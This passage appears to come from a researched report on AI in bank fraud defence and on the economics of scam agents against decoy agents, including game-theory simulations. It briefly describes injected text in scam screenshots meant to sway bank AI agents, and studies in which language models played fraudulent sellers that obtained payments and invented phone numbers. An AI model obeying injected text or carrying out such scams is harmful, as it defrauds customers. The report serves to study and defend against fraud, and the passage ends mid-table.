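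The percentages do not predict results at banks. The main test had only 80 results per setting, from 20 conversations for each combination of two test sets and two language models. The larger follow-up tests used only one of the models, which was very small. The defender was also instructed to prefer rejection when the extra information suggested fraud. The adaptive scammer had little chance to adapt because any rejection ended the conversation, whereas a caller in FraudBench could try something else after a refusal.

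### Why most alarms can be false

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate agent can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, of which 50 are fraudulent. Its agent catches 90% of the fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 45 fraudsters and 199 honest callers, so only about 18% of the people it flags are fraudsters.

If criminals automate their calls and make 450 more, an equally accurate agent would miss 50 fraudsters instead of 5. To miss only 5, it would have to catch 99% of the fraudsters.

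The bank could make the agent stricter by lowering the risk score at which it flags a call, but the agent would then flag more honest callers too. The size of that increase depends on how clearly the scores separate fraudsters from honest callers. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, an agent with the original accuracy would have to flag about 16% of honest callers to catch 99% of fraudsters.

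| Illustrative case | Fraudulent calls | Caught | Missed | Honest callers flagged | Share of flagged callers who are fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| Ten times as much fraud | 500 | 450 | 50 | 199 | 69% |
| Ten times as much fraud, stricter agent | 500 | 495 | 5 | About 1,560 | 24% |

When fraud increases, each alarm is more likely to be right, but there are also more alarms. If a person reviews every flagged call, the workload rises from 244 calls to 649, and to more than 2,000 with the stricter agent. The bank could avoid this trade-off with an agent that better distinguishes fraudsters from customers. The extra calls might also be easier to recognise if one program makes all of them and reuses the same story.

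An older study of real bank data found a similar share of false alarms. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Lloyds Banking Group*, Wedge and colleagues found that only about one in five transactions flagged as fraudulent were actually fraud. About one in six customers had a valid transaction declined in the previous year. The study predates banks' use of conversational AI agents and concerns payments, not calls.

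A 2% false alarm rate on payments would be far too high for a large bank. CommBank (2026) processes more than 20 million payments a day, so that rate would mean about 400,000 false alarms daily. The bank sends a little over 40,000 warnings a day through its app, or about one for every 500 payments, and doesn't report how many are false.

### Who decides at real banks

In June 2026 the UK's Lloyds Banking Group announced a system of several AI agents that work in the background while an employee talks to a customer. The agents check the caller's identity, analyse transactions and assess the risk of a scam. The employee makes the final decision and can override the agents, according to FF News' *Lloyds Banking Group Deploys Agentic AI to Strengthen Real-Time Fraud Protection* (2026).

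CommBank uses an AI agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them, but its fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, so one bad rule could affect many customers at once.

NatWest, another British bank, plans to let customers report and resolve fraud cases by chatting with a future version of its AI assistant, Cora, according to NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology*. In March 2025, most NatWest customers still preferred to report fraud by phone, RTÉ reported.

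A human reviewer can be fooled too. The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* describes how scammers used an artificial voice to persuade a bank manager to approve a $35 million transfer. Questioning the customer can also fail, because the scammer may have supplied the answers. Lloyds Bank (2026) warns that criminals sometimes tell victims that their own bank is involved in the fraud, then coach them to lie if staff ask why they are moving money.

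Lloyds has planned a tool called Scam Check that relies less on the customer's word. If an online purchase looks suspicious, the customer answers a few questions and uploads screenshots of the item, and software looks for signs of a scam. However, the scammer may have written the listing in the screenshot and could have added text to influence the software. FraudBench includes attacks of this kind, and the four agents resisted 27 of the 36. That result comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show how often fraudsters try this on real banks.

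Banks can't simply treat software as a sign of fraud, either. Hale (2026) reports on unvetted agents in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Some of these agents, like some automated callers, may be working for honest customers.

### Frozen accounts

A bank that suspects fraud may freeze an account, which can do serious harm if the suspicion is wrong. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it and almost ruined the business. Eighteen months later, he had sued the bank and was still trying to get the money back, according to *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026). Horn's case shows how long a freeze can last, but it isn't evidence that an AI system made the decision.

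Human review can also be hard on customers. *DRN-5926659*, a UK Financial Ombudsman Service decision from early 2026, describes how Lloyds blocked Mrs J's online banking after her daughter had helped her make several payments. According to the daughter, staff took Mrs J into a private room alone, although she was unwell, and made her watch videos about scams. The bank then involved the police. The daughter said there had been no scam, and that the two people who later came to the house seemed to have been impersonating police officers.

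The ombudsman rejected the complaint. He sympathised with Mrs J but found that the bank had good reason to be concerned and had been trying to protect her. He didn't say whether anyone had been scamming her. To a bank, a daughter helping her mother make payments can look much like a scammer guiding a victim, and an AI agent would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

Banks can get into trouble for doing too little or too much. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6236187*, a decision about NatWest, explains that banks must weigh the risk of fraud against the inconvenience of delaying legitimate payments. A bank that ignores clear warning signs may be liable for the customer's loss. AI could make banks more cautious by creating a record of those signs. *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, by Gilfix and Gicqueau, argues that stored alerts and review decisions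 may affect lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment. An employee may be able to override the AI, but doing so leaves evidence that the bank released the payment despite a warning.

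## What conversations cost each side once both are automated

Scammers, like banks, lose money by spending time on the wrong people. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer the replies, and most of the people who respond drop out before they pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) used this cost to explain why so many scam emails use a story that most readers recognise at once. On a website that catalogued such emails, 51% of them named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country. Scammers invent the rest of the story, so they could just as easily claim to be in Switzerland.

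Herley argues that the familiar story drives off sceptical people before the scammer spends any effort on them. Fewer people reply, but a larger share of them pay. The invented figures below compare two openings, assuming each victim sends $1,000.

| Opening | People who reply | People who pay | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.10 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 20 | $0 | $19,900 |
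| Absurd | 50 | 10 | $9,000 | $9,995 |

If each conversation costs $20, Herley's illustrative figure, the absurd story is more profitable even though it loses half the victims. At ten cents, the plausible story earns twice as much.

Herley supports the argument with a mathematical model and the catalogue of emails, not with an experiment that varied the wording. Scammers may have copied emails that worked for others. But the argument doesn't require any scammer to have calculated this, because those whose emails attracted too many doubters would have earned less and had more reason to quit.

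### More people worth talking to

According to Herley's model, talking to everyone is profitable when the share of people who would pay is greater than

*C* / (*G* + *C*)

where *C* is the cost of a conversation and *G* is the net profit from a victim. If a victim is worth $2,000, a $20 conversation requires about 1 person in 100 to be a potential victim. A ten-cent conversation requires only 1 in 20,000. Herley guessed that perhaps 1 person in 10,000, or even fewer, would fall for the Nigerian story, so a machine might be able to talk to everyone and still make money.

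Cheap conversation also makes it safer to start a scam business. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The scammer has roughly a 60% chance of running out of money before the first victim pays. At ten cents per attempt, the same budget would find about 100 victims. The scammer would also learn from those victims' conversations what a good prospect looks like, which Herley thought was nearly impossible when victims are rare.

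In *LLMs and Phishing*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2023, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted that language models would remove the labour cost that gives scammers a reason to use the implausible Nigerian story. They expected a subtle, flexible chatbot to fool many more people than a story about a king's lost billions would. If they are right, people who can spot a crude scam are less safe than they used to be, because scammers no longer have a reason to avoid them.

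### Decoys that answer everything

An absurd story doesn't put off a decoy agent. If 50 decoys replied to each email in the table, they would make up about 5% of the replies to the plausible email and half of the replies to the absurd one, because the absurd email drives away most of the people.

If each conversation costs the scammer $20, these 50 decoys cost $1,000, and 450 decoys would wipe out the profit from the absurd email. At ten cents per conversation, the 50 decoys cost only $5, and it would take almost 100,000 decoys to wipe out the profit.

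In 2012, Herley recommended a similar approach, adding plausible targets who will never pay, as human scambaiters already did for sport. When victims make up a smaller share of the available targets, a scammer also has to be choosier. In one example, a scammer pursues 82% of potential victims when they make up a tenth of the population but only 34% when they make up a hundredth, and the number of actual victims falls by a factor of 24. With rarer victims and other assumptions, Herley gets a factor of 1,000.

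Decoys can't reduce the number of victims by factors that large, because those factors reflect both fewer people who would pay and a scammer who pursues a smaller share of them. Decoys can cause only the second effect. In the first example, they would reduce victims from 82% to 34% of those who would pay, a factor of about 2.4, and this would take nine decoys for every real person in the pool. That ratio is much more feasible among the few people who reply than among everyone who gets the email.

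### The break-even share

How many decoys it takes to make a scam unprofitable depends on what each decoy costs the scammer. A simple formula needs these quantities:

- ρ is the decoy share, the fraction of the scammer's conversations that are with decoys.
- *q* is the chance that a real target pays, and *V* is the amount they pay.
- *C* is the cost of a conversation.
- *d* is the chance that a decoy learns an account, and *M* is the cost of replacing that account.

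The scammer's average profit per conversation is

(1 − ρ)*qV* − *C* − ρ*dM*

The first term is income from real targets, and the last is the cost of accounts exposed to decoys. Setting the profit to zero and solving for ρ gives the break-even decoy share:

ρ* = (*qV* − *C*) / (*qV* + *dM*)

Suppose 1% of real targets pay $2,000, so *qV* is $20. Suppose also that a fifth of decoys expose an account, close to the rate in the email study by Siadati and colleagues, and that each account costs $200 to replace, so *dM* is $40. All these amounts are illustrative.

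| Cost of a conversation | Break-even if decoys only waste time | Break-even if decoys also expose accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (human labour) | 75% | 25% |
| $1 (machine, longer voice call) | 95% | 32% |
| $0.10 (machine, text) | 99.5% | 33% |

If decoys only waste time, a scammer using human labour breaks even at 3 decoys per real target, and one using machine text breaks even at 199. If decoys also expose the scammer's accounts, switching to machine text raises the break-even point only from one decoy for every three real targets to about one for every two. It wouldn't rise further even if conversation were free, because the scammer would still have to replace the exposed accounts.

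The formula assumes that a conversation costs the same with a decoy as with a real target, and that the scammer never drops a suspected decoy. The break-even share would be lower if decoys kept chatting for weeks, and higher if scammers quickly recognised them. The formula also counts the full replacement cost for every account whose details a decoy obtains. *dM* is smaller if the bank doesn't close the account, if several decoys obtain the same one, or if a victim has already reported it.

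Even below the break-even share, decoys can reduce harm by taking up the time of a scammer with limited staff.

### Current prices

Ten cents is a realistic price for an automated text conversation, and some cost less. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), language models acted out a marketplace scam in which a seller offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with the same model playing the buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each for both sides together.

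The buyers paid in 61% of these conversations, but Squire had designed them to be persuadable, so the rate doesn't apply to real people. The scam could still be profitable at a much lower rate. If one real buyer in 1,000 sent $35, the conversations needed to find that buyer would cost about $15. The scammer would also have to choose a suitable model, because Grok refused every time and Claude Opus usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery. Four of the cheaper models cost less than half a cent for each payment they obtained.

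These conversations were short, with payments usually coming by the third turn. A decoy needs to last longer. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its decoy for phone scams would cost 10 to 30 cents per conversation using DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model. In simulated calls, the DeepSeek decoy lasted an average of 42 turns, with three requests to the model per turn. The estimate uses DeepSeek's text prices, so speech would cost extra.

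Commercial services charge by the reply or by the minute. Google Cloud's *Conversational Agents Pricing* covers both text and voice. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list also covers voice, as does *We cut our pricing for Conversational AI*, an announcement from the artificial-voice company ElevenLabs.

| Service | Price | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, text | 0.7 to 1.2 cents per request | 20 replies: 14 to 24 cents |
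| OpenAI, voice | 5 cents per minute, plus the model behind the voice | 10 minutes: 50 cents or more |
| Google Cloud, voice | 6 to 12 cents per minute | 10 minutes: 60 cents to $1.20 |
| ElevenLabs, voice | 8 to 10 cents per minute | 10 minutes: 80 cents to $1 |

An hour of automated speech therefore costs roughly $3 to $7, a range that includes the $5 assumed for human labour. OpenAI also charges for time when both parties are silent, so a scammer with a rented voice agent keeps paying when a decoy like Apate's "Angelina" stalls by saying she is getting a glass of water.

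If the scammer and the defender rent voice agents at the same rate, wasting ten minutes of the scammer's time costs them both the same amount. Against a human scammer, the defender had the advantage of using cheap machine time to take up a person's working hours.

Criminals may avoid these prices by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers, in which case they would pay for equipment and electricity instead. The table also leaves out connection charges for phone calls.

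The $5 for human labour is assumed, not measured, and may be too high for scam compounds, where many workers are trafficked. If so, a compound that replaced its workers would save less than the difference between $5 and ten cents per conversation. Even so, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* argues that language models could take over the repetitive chat at lower cost. The researchers had no reports of fully automated scams, but they expected falling prices and wider technical knowledge to lead to them eventually.

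A defender's budget goes hundreds of times further when decoys expose accounts that a bank can act on than when they only waste a scammer's time. In the example with ten-cent scam conversations, it takes 199 time-wasting decoys per real target to cancel the scammer's $19.90 profit. Those decoy conversations would cost the defender $20 to $60 at the rate estimated by Basta and colleagues. If the decoys expose accounts, one decoy for every two real targets is enough, at a cost of 5 to 15 cents per real target.

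### What stays scarce

A chatbot can persuade someone to send money, but the scammer still needs a way to collect it. Herley noted that criminals can steal millions of bank passwords but still have to recruit and manage mules to empty the accounts. For the marketplace scam, Squire adds that a scammer needs a real listing and a seller account that moderators don't delete.

Phone numbers and identities are harder to fake outside a simulation. Squire's most cautious buyer refused to pay a stranger without some sign that the person was real, such as a phone number, a full name or a profile with some history. When the seller played along with the scam, this buyer paid in 21% of conversations, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three buyer types. Some sellers overcame the objection by inventing a name and number. The model Kimi gave this buyer a phone number in 16 conversations and was paid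 in all of them.

All 33 phone numbers that the models invented began with 555, as numbers in fiction often do. The simulated buyers had no way to call them, but a real buyer could have tried. A scammer needs a working number and a person or another agent to answer it to pass that check. A profile with a history takes time to build or money to buy, and workers in scam compounds used identities that cost $70 to $100. The scammer can reuse an identity in many conversations until somebody reports it, so it adds little time or expense to each one.

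Defenders run short of similar things, as Chatterbox's designers did with their eight WhatsApp accounts.

The senior specialists who take over when a scam turns to money are also scarce, and their time changes the break-even calculation. Suppose the early chat costs ten cents, a tenth of real targets reach a specialist, and each hand-off costs $30 in specialist time. A real target then yields an average of $16.90 out of the original $20. If half of the decoys reach a specialist, each decoy costs the scammer $15.10 on average. Even if no decoy ever learns an account, the break-even share of decoys is about 53%, compared with 99.5% for a fully automated scam.

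### Fifty accounts and 1,000 identities

Satyam and colleagues simulated what happens when a scammer starts to run out of accounts. In their campaigns, the scammer has 50 mule accounts and the defender has 1,000 email identities, and neither can get more. The scammer loses an account whenever a decoy captures its details. The defender loses an identity when a conversation breaks down because the scammer recognises the decoy. A campaign ends when either side runs out.

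The researchers then scaled up the scam by factors of up to eight. They had the scammer contact more people per day, pay less for each turn of conversation, or spread its messages over a larger population with the same number of decoys, and they also ran campaigns that combined all three changes. The scammer ran out of accounts first in all 16 runs.

The table compares the normal campaign with the eightfold change. The disclosure rate is the share of all decoy conversations in which the decoy captured an account. Payoffs are in the model's own units, not dollars, and the last column is the payoff per conversation times the number of conversations.

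| Change | Conversations before accounts ran out | Disclosure rate | Payoff per conversation | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster contact | 681 → 672 | About 24% in both | 23.8 → 23.7 | About 16,000 in both |
| Cheaper turns | 758 → 543 | 21.8% → 32.1% | 29.3 → 40.1 | About 22,000 in both |
| Wider coverage | 1,077 → 3,934 | 16.4% → 39.4% | 27.3 → 51.8 | 29,000 → 204,000 |

The three normal campaigns should have been similar, but they lasted between 681 and 1,077 conversations, so small differences in the table mean little. The effect of wider coverage is far too large for this variation to explain.

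A rough formula accounts for most of these results:

conversations before accounts run out ≈ 50 / (decoy share × disclosure rate)

With a decoy share of 30% and a disclosure rate of 24%, the formula gives about 690 conversations. Contacting people faster changes neither percentage, so the scammer has almost the same number of conversations, but the campaign lasts 0.08 days instead of 0.68.

When turns are cheaper, the scammer is more patient, and conversations last 13.4 turns on average instead of 9.9. This gives decoys more time to obtain an account. The scammer earns about 37% more per conversation but has 28% fewer conversations, so its total earnings hardly change.

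Wider coverage is the only change that reduces the decoy share. At eight times the population, the share falls from 30% to about 4%. The scammer then has less reason to be suspicious, and each decoy becomes more than twice as likely to capture an account. But because decoys are so much rarer, the scammer still loses accounts much more slowly and meets many more real victims in the meantime. Its total payoff is about seven times as high.

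The defender could respond by running eight times as many decoys. The extra conversations would be affordable at 10 to 30 cents each, but finding enough believable identities could be harder, especially on services that require a phone number.

The simulations' starting numbers almost guaranteed that scammers would run out of resources before defenders did, so the results can't show that this happens generally. At the disclosure rates in the table, decoys needed only about 130 to 300 conversations to expose all 50 accounts. The defender would have had identities left even if each conversation had used one up.

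### When both sides can buy more

A real scam operation would replace its accounts. At 1,000 conversations a day, with the same decoy share of 30% and disclosure rate of 24%, it would lose about 72 accounts a day. If it could get 72 new ones every day, it could continue indefinitely. If it could get only ten, it could hold about 140 conversations a day, even if its software could handle more. Software that talked eight times as fast would let it hold eight times as many conversations only if it could also get eight times as many accounts.

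Replacing captured accounts also adds a recurring expense for the scammer. In the simulation, each turn spent with a decoy lowers the scammer's payoff, but losing an account only brings the end of the campaign closer. In the dollar example, the scammer earns an average of $14 per conversation when 30% of conversations are with decoys. If accounts cost $200 each, replacing them costs $14.40 per conversation, so the scam loses money even if talking is free. At $50 per account, replacement costs $3.60 per conversation and the scam remains very profitable.

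How quickly banks close accounts matters as much as the price. Satyam and colleagues assume that the scammer has to retire an account as soon as a decoy captures its details. If the bank takes a week to close the account, the scammer can collect payments through it for another week, and the decoy does much less damage than in the simulation.

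## A game model of scam agents against decoy agents

The simulated scammers who ran out of mule accounts followed a strategy that Satyam and colleagues had computed for a single conversation. The computation uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. A "game" consists of the players, the actions each can take, what each knows, and how much each outcome is worth to them.

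### What each side knows

The scammer in the model is talking to either a real victim or a decoy. Game theorists call this the other party's type, and the scammer can't see it. The scammer knows only the share of decoys, ρ, which is 30% in the standard version, so it starts out 70% confident that the other party is real.

The conversation moves through the stages of trust, hook, request and disclosure. It can also enter a breakdown stage, in which the scammer has become suspicious but hasn't left. Each stage has a short list of possible actions. In the request stage, for example, the scammer can ask for payment, apply pressure, name a payment method or leave. The decoy can claim technical trouble, ask for clarification, make an excuse, partly comply or ask how to pay.

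The decoy knows the stage and the scammer's latest action, but not how suspicious the scammer is. Real victims follow fixed habits instead of planning.

### How the scammer's belief changes

After each exchange, the scammer receives a green, yellow or red signal, which stands for everything in the other party's behaviour that might seem genuine or suspicious.

| Signal | Chance from a victim | Chance from a decoy | Effect on the odds that it is a victim |
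|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | Multiplied by 3.5 |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | Halved |
| Red | 5% | 30% | Divided by 6 |

The scammer updates its belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

new *p* = *vp* / (*vp* + *d*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the scammer's belief that it is talking to a victim, and *v* and *d* are the chances that a victim or a decoy would produce the signal. If *p* is 0.70 and the signal is yellow, the new belief is 0.25 × 0.70 divided by (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30), or 0.54. A red signal in the next exchange lowers it to 0.16.

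The belief affects how far the conversation gets. The chance of moving from trust to the hook in any exchange is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−5(*p* − 0.40)))

which is 82% when *p* is 0.70 but only 23% when it is 0.16. A decoy that arouses suspicion early may therefore never reach the stage where the scammer reveals an account.

Mimicry, β, makes a decoy's signals more like a victim's. The new chance of each signal is (1 − β) times the decoy's original chance plus β times the victim's. With β at 0.5, a decoy produces green 45% of the time, yellow 37.5% and red 17.5%. Yellow and red signals are then weaker evidence of a decoy, and the scammer's belief that the target is a victim falls from 0.70 to 0.61 after yellow and then to 0.31 after red.

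Raising detection, γ, makes the signals more revealing, because victims produce more green signals and decoys produce more red ones. At γ = 1, a single signal is enough for the scammer to tell a decoy from a victim. At γ = 0, the scammer still has the information in the table, although Satyam and colleagues sometimes describe this setting as one in which the scammer can't tell the two apart.

They chose the probabilities so that each signal would reveal only a little, but the evidence adds up quickly. On average, each signal from a decoy cuts the scammer's odds that it is talking to a victim by a factor of about 1.9. At that rate, six signals lower the scammer's belief that it has a victim from 70% to 5%. The average simulated conversation has about ten turns, or five exchanges, because each side's action counts as a turn.

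### What each outcome is worth

The payoffs are in points.

| Event | Scammer | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange with a decoy | −5 | +3 |
| An exchange with a victim | 0 | Not present |
| A victim pays | +100 | Not present |
| A decoy captures an account | 0 | +150 |
| The scammer quits | −20 | 0 |

Giving the scammer a payoff of zero when its account is captured is a serious flaw. In the longer campaigns the scammer has to retire an exposed account, but its strategy comes from the payoffs for one conversation, where losing an account carries no penalty.

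A scammer loses 20 points for quitting. Suppose it has reached the disclosure stage and its belief that the target is a real victim has fallen to 5%, the lowest the model allows. If it shares its account details, the conversation should end after about two more exchanges, and it loses roughly 11 points. In the model, the scammer therefore does better by giving its account details to an almost certain decoy than by leaving, whereas a real scammer could just block the number.

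Only a few of the model's numbers come from data. Satyam and colleagues fitted the costs of quitting and of an exchange with a decoy to the email study by Siadati and colleagues, and took the chance that a conversation starts from that study's reply rate. Satyam and colleagues chose the signal probabilities, the two rewards and the chances of moving between stages themselves.

The fitted model gives a disclosure rate of 22.9% across all decoy conversations. This is between the email study's rates of 17.7% for conversations opened and about 32% for those answered. Settings that came closer to 32% produced scammers who almost never quit, which the researchers considered unrealistic.

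They argue that the exact values don't matter as long as four conditions hold:

- Capturing an account is worth more than a victim's payment, and both are worth more than zero.
- Each exchange with a decoy costs the scammer something.
- Capturing an account is worth more than the cost of quitting.
- Capturing an account is worth more than the total cost of the exchanges needed to reach disclosure.

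The last two conditions compare the decoy's reward with the scammer's costs. The scammer never receives the decoy's 150 points, so those points can't give the scammer a reason to stay. If a victim's payment were worth 1 point instead of 100, all four conditions would still hold, but the scam would lose money at a decoy share of 5%.

### Finding strategies that fit each other

In this game, the scammer's strategy gives an action for each level of belief at every stage. The program rounds belief to one of ten values between 0.05 and 0.95. The decoy's strategy gives a response to every action the scammer might take in each stage.

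The program uses backward induction to find the scammer's best plan against a given decoy, starting at the end of the conversation. With one exchange left, it compares the expected payoff of each action. It then moves back one exchange and compares the actions again, taking into account what the scammer would do next in each case. It continues like this for 25 exchanges.

The program finds the decoy's best plan in a similar way, except that it has to estimate the scammer's belief from what the scammer does. For example, if only confident scammers name a payment method, a scammer who names one is probably confident.

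Each plan is the best reply to the other side's current plan, so changing one can make the other out of date. When decoys press harder for account details, scammers leave sooner. Decoys then have a reason to ease off, which makes it safer for scammers to stay. To keep the plans from cycling, the program moves each one only 20% of the way towards its new best reply, then recalculates both best replies. It stops when the plans barely change between rounds, which took fewer than 50 rounds at every setting. The result is an approximate equilibrium, where neither side could gain much by changing only its own plan.

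If the plans keep switching between two versions, the program averages the two and stops. The average isn't necessarily an equilibrium, and the researchers don't report how often this happened.

They then simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting. In the standard version, about 600 of these are with decoys, so chance can move a disclosure rate of 23% by more than three percentage points in either direction. Small differences in the results below may therefore be random.

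### When the scam stops paying

Satyam and colleagues varied the decoy share from 5% to 80% and recalculated both plans each time. The scammer's average profit fell steadily and became negative between 55% and 60%.

Scammers also became more suspicious as decoys became more common, which made each decoy less productive. Scammers quit fewer than 1% of conversations at a decoy share of 5%, and 77.6% at a share of 80%.

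| Decoy share | Disclosure rate, all decoy conversations | Accounts captured per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.4% | About 20 |
| 10% | About 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 22.9% | About 69 |
| 45% | About 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | About 28 |

The number of captured accounts peaked at a decoy share of about 45%, below the point at which the scam loses money. A defender who mainly wants information should therefore stop adding decoys sooner than one who wants to drive scammers out of business.

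The gains from adding decoys shrink well before 45%, though. The first 100 decoys per 1,000 contacts yield 39 accounts, while going from 300 decoys to 450 adds only about 12. A difference that small could be due to chance, so the peak may not be exactly at 45%. Unless decoys are almost free, a defender would probably do better to stop earlier.

Real victims who reached a scammer were hardly any safer. For most shares of decoys among the contacts, about half of these victims paid, and the proportion fell only when decoys were very common. The total number of victims fell because each decoy replaced a real person among the 1,000 contacts. If a scam agent can contact more people, a decoy doesn't replace anyone, and it protects people only by exposing accounts or making the business unprofitable.

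The 55% to 60% threshold also depends on conversation being expensive for the scammer. Each exchange with a decoy costs the scammer 5 points, or 5% of a victim's payment. If the payment is $2,000, each exchange costs $100, whereas an entire automated text conversation can cost ten cents. The model is meant to describe automated scammers, but its cost per exchange is far higher than a human worker's would be.

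In the standard version of the simulations, the scammer earns an average of 52.9 points from a victim and loses an average of 32.3 to a decoy. If neither side changed its behaviour, the scam would break even at a decoy share of 52.9 / (52.9 + 32.3), or about 62%, which is close to the simulated threshold. The same calculation works for other costs.

| Assumption | Approximate break-even decoy share |
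|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 62% |
| Each exposed account also costs the scammer 100 points | 49% |
| Exchanges cost one eighth as much | 93% |
| Both changes | 62% |

The rows with a smaller penalty for each exchange use results from simulations in which Satyam and colleagues reduced that penalty. A scammer that lost 100 points for every exposed account would guard its accounts more carefully, so the second and fourth figures are probably too low.

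The last row returns to 62% only because the two errors happen to cancel out at a cost of 100 points per account. If an account cost 10 points, the share would be about 89%. The model gives good reason to think that some threshold exists, but almost no reason to place it at 55% to 60%.

The scammer's profit also differs between two tables in the paper, without explanation. One gives 28.03 points per conversation in the standard version, while the other gives 14.81 for the same levels of mimicry and detection and the same disclosure rate. If the lower figure is right, the break-even share could also be different.

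### How hard a decoy should press

A decoy in the disclosure stage can press for account details or play along and wait. If the scammer decides to go ahead, a decoy that presses captures the account 85% of the time, compared with 30% for one that does something else. But pressing also raises the chance of a red signal from 30% to about 52%.

Satyam and colleagues compared decoys that could press with decoys that never did.

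| Detection, γ | Disclosure rate, pressing decoys | Disclosure rate, cautious decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.4% |

Pressing more than doubled the disclosure rate when signals were least revealing, but a modest improvement in detection removed almost all of this advantage. A defender that tested its decoys today might conclude that pressing works, then see results fall sharply when scammers start using better detection software.

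The size of the initial advantage depends largely on the 85% and 30% that the researchers assumed, and it varied between their experiments. The gap was much smaller in a later comparison at the same level of detection, where pressing decoys obtained an account in 20.6% of conversations and cautious ones in 14.2%.

The model distinguishes pressing the scammer from asking how to pay. The researchers class a request for payment instructions as compliant behaviour, which makes a decoy look more like a victim. This is sensible, because someone who intends to send money has to know where to send it. The Chatterbox persona did the same when it offered to invest a small sum and asked for the details. A decoy's request for a second account is harder to justify if it hasn't tried the first.

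Basta and colleagues studied tactics with a different game, in which language models wrote the dialogue. The scammer posed as someone from a bank and tried to get a payment card's details, while the decoy tried to keep the call going by slowly giving out false ones. Each side had ten tactics, such as urgency and reassurance for the scammer, and delay and questions for the decoy. GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek each played both sides in 100 calls, using scores from the last 20 games to help choose their tactics.

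The researchers calculated the average score for each pair of tactics and used these scores to find an equilibrium for each model. Delay was part of the decoy's equilibrium strategy for all three models. At equilibrium, DeepSeek's decoy would ask questions 72% of the time, and it did so in 70% of its turns.

Basta and colleagues conclude that decoys do better when they play closer to equilibrium. Their own results don't support this.

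| Model | Distance from equilibrium | Games the scammer won |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.102 | 41% |
| Mixtral | 0.158 | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 0.206 | 49% |

Mixtral was closer to its equilibrium than GPT-4 was to its own, but Mixtral lost far more often. Each model's equilibrium was calculated from calls in which it played both scammer and decoy, so being close to it may not help against a different scammer.

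The bigger limitation is that this game leaves out the scammer's doubt about whether the victim is a decoy. Constant questions may work well on a scammer who never considers this possibility. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, asking for clarification counts as stalling, and a decoy that stalls produces a yellow signal about 62% of the time.

The two games differ on whether quitting benefits the scammer. A scammer that quits gains 15 points in the game by Basta and colleagues, where the scammer's gain is always the decoy's loss, and loses 20 in the other. The true value probably depends on how many other targets are waiting, since a scam agent with plenty of them would lose almost nothing by quitting.

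### Patient and impatient scammers

Some scammers leave at the first sign of trouble, while others continue long after they should have become suspicious. Satyam and colleagues compared a cautious scammer and a persistent one with the equilibrium scammer. The decoys used the same strategy against all three.

| Scammer | Conversations the scammer quit | Disclosure rate, pressing decoys | Disclosure rate, cautious decoys | Scammer's profit against pressing decoys |
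|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 33% | 9.9% | 5.8% | 22.0 |
| Equilibrium | 14% | 20.6% | 14.2% | 29.9 |
| Persistent | 0% | 33.1% | 22.2% | 31.7 |

Persistent scammers revealed more than three times as many accounts as cautious scammers. They earned slightly more than the equilibrium scammer against pressing decoys and slightly less against cautious decoys, but both differences in earnings are small enough to be due to chance.

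Patience appears harmless to the scammer partly because the model has no penalty for exposed accounts. If each exposed account reduced profit by 100 points, the persistent scammer would earn about 22.0 against pressing decoys, less than the equilibrium scammer's 24.1. An automated scammer spends little on long conversations, but its accounts are expensive, so its best plan may be to chat patiently for weeks and become very cautious just before it names an account. None of the three simulated scammers does this.

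### Do equal improvements favour the decoy?

The paper claims that decoys gain an advantage when both sides improve at the same pace. Satyam and colleagues tested many combinations of mimicry and detection. When only mimicry improved, from 0 to 0.75, the disclosure rate rose from 22.9% to 51.8%. The rate fell to 2.4% when only detection improved, from 0 to 1.

The paper reports three further combinations for "equal pace". The disclosure rate was 23.3% with detection at 0.10 and mimicry at 0.25, 30.0% at 0.25 and 0.50, and 36.7% at 0.50 and 0.75. Mimicry is higher than detection in every pair, so none of them tests what happens when the two are equal.

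The neighbouring results suggest that equal progress in mimicry and detection changes the disclosure rate much less. With mimicry at 0.25, raising detection from 0 to 0.10 lowered the rate from 26.6% to 23.3%. At a detection level of 0.25 it would probably be lower still, so no higher than the 22.9% at the start. With mimicry at 0.50, the rate was 30.0% at a detection level of 0.25 and 8.7% at 1. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at 0.50, again no improvement. The true figure could be lower, because disclosure tends to fall fastest when detection first improves.

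The signal formulas lead to the same conclusion. The table shows how much each signal lowers the scammer's odds that a decoy is a victim, averaged over many signals. A higher number means the scammer recognises decoys faster.

| Mimicry | Detection in the paper's "equal pace" | Odds divided by | Detection equal to mimicry | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
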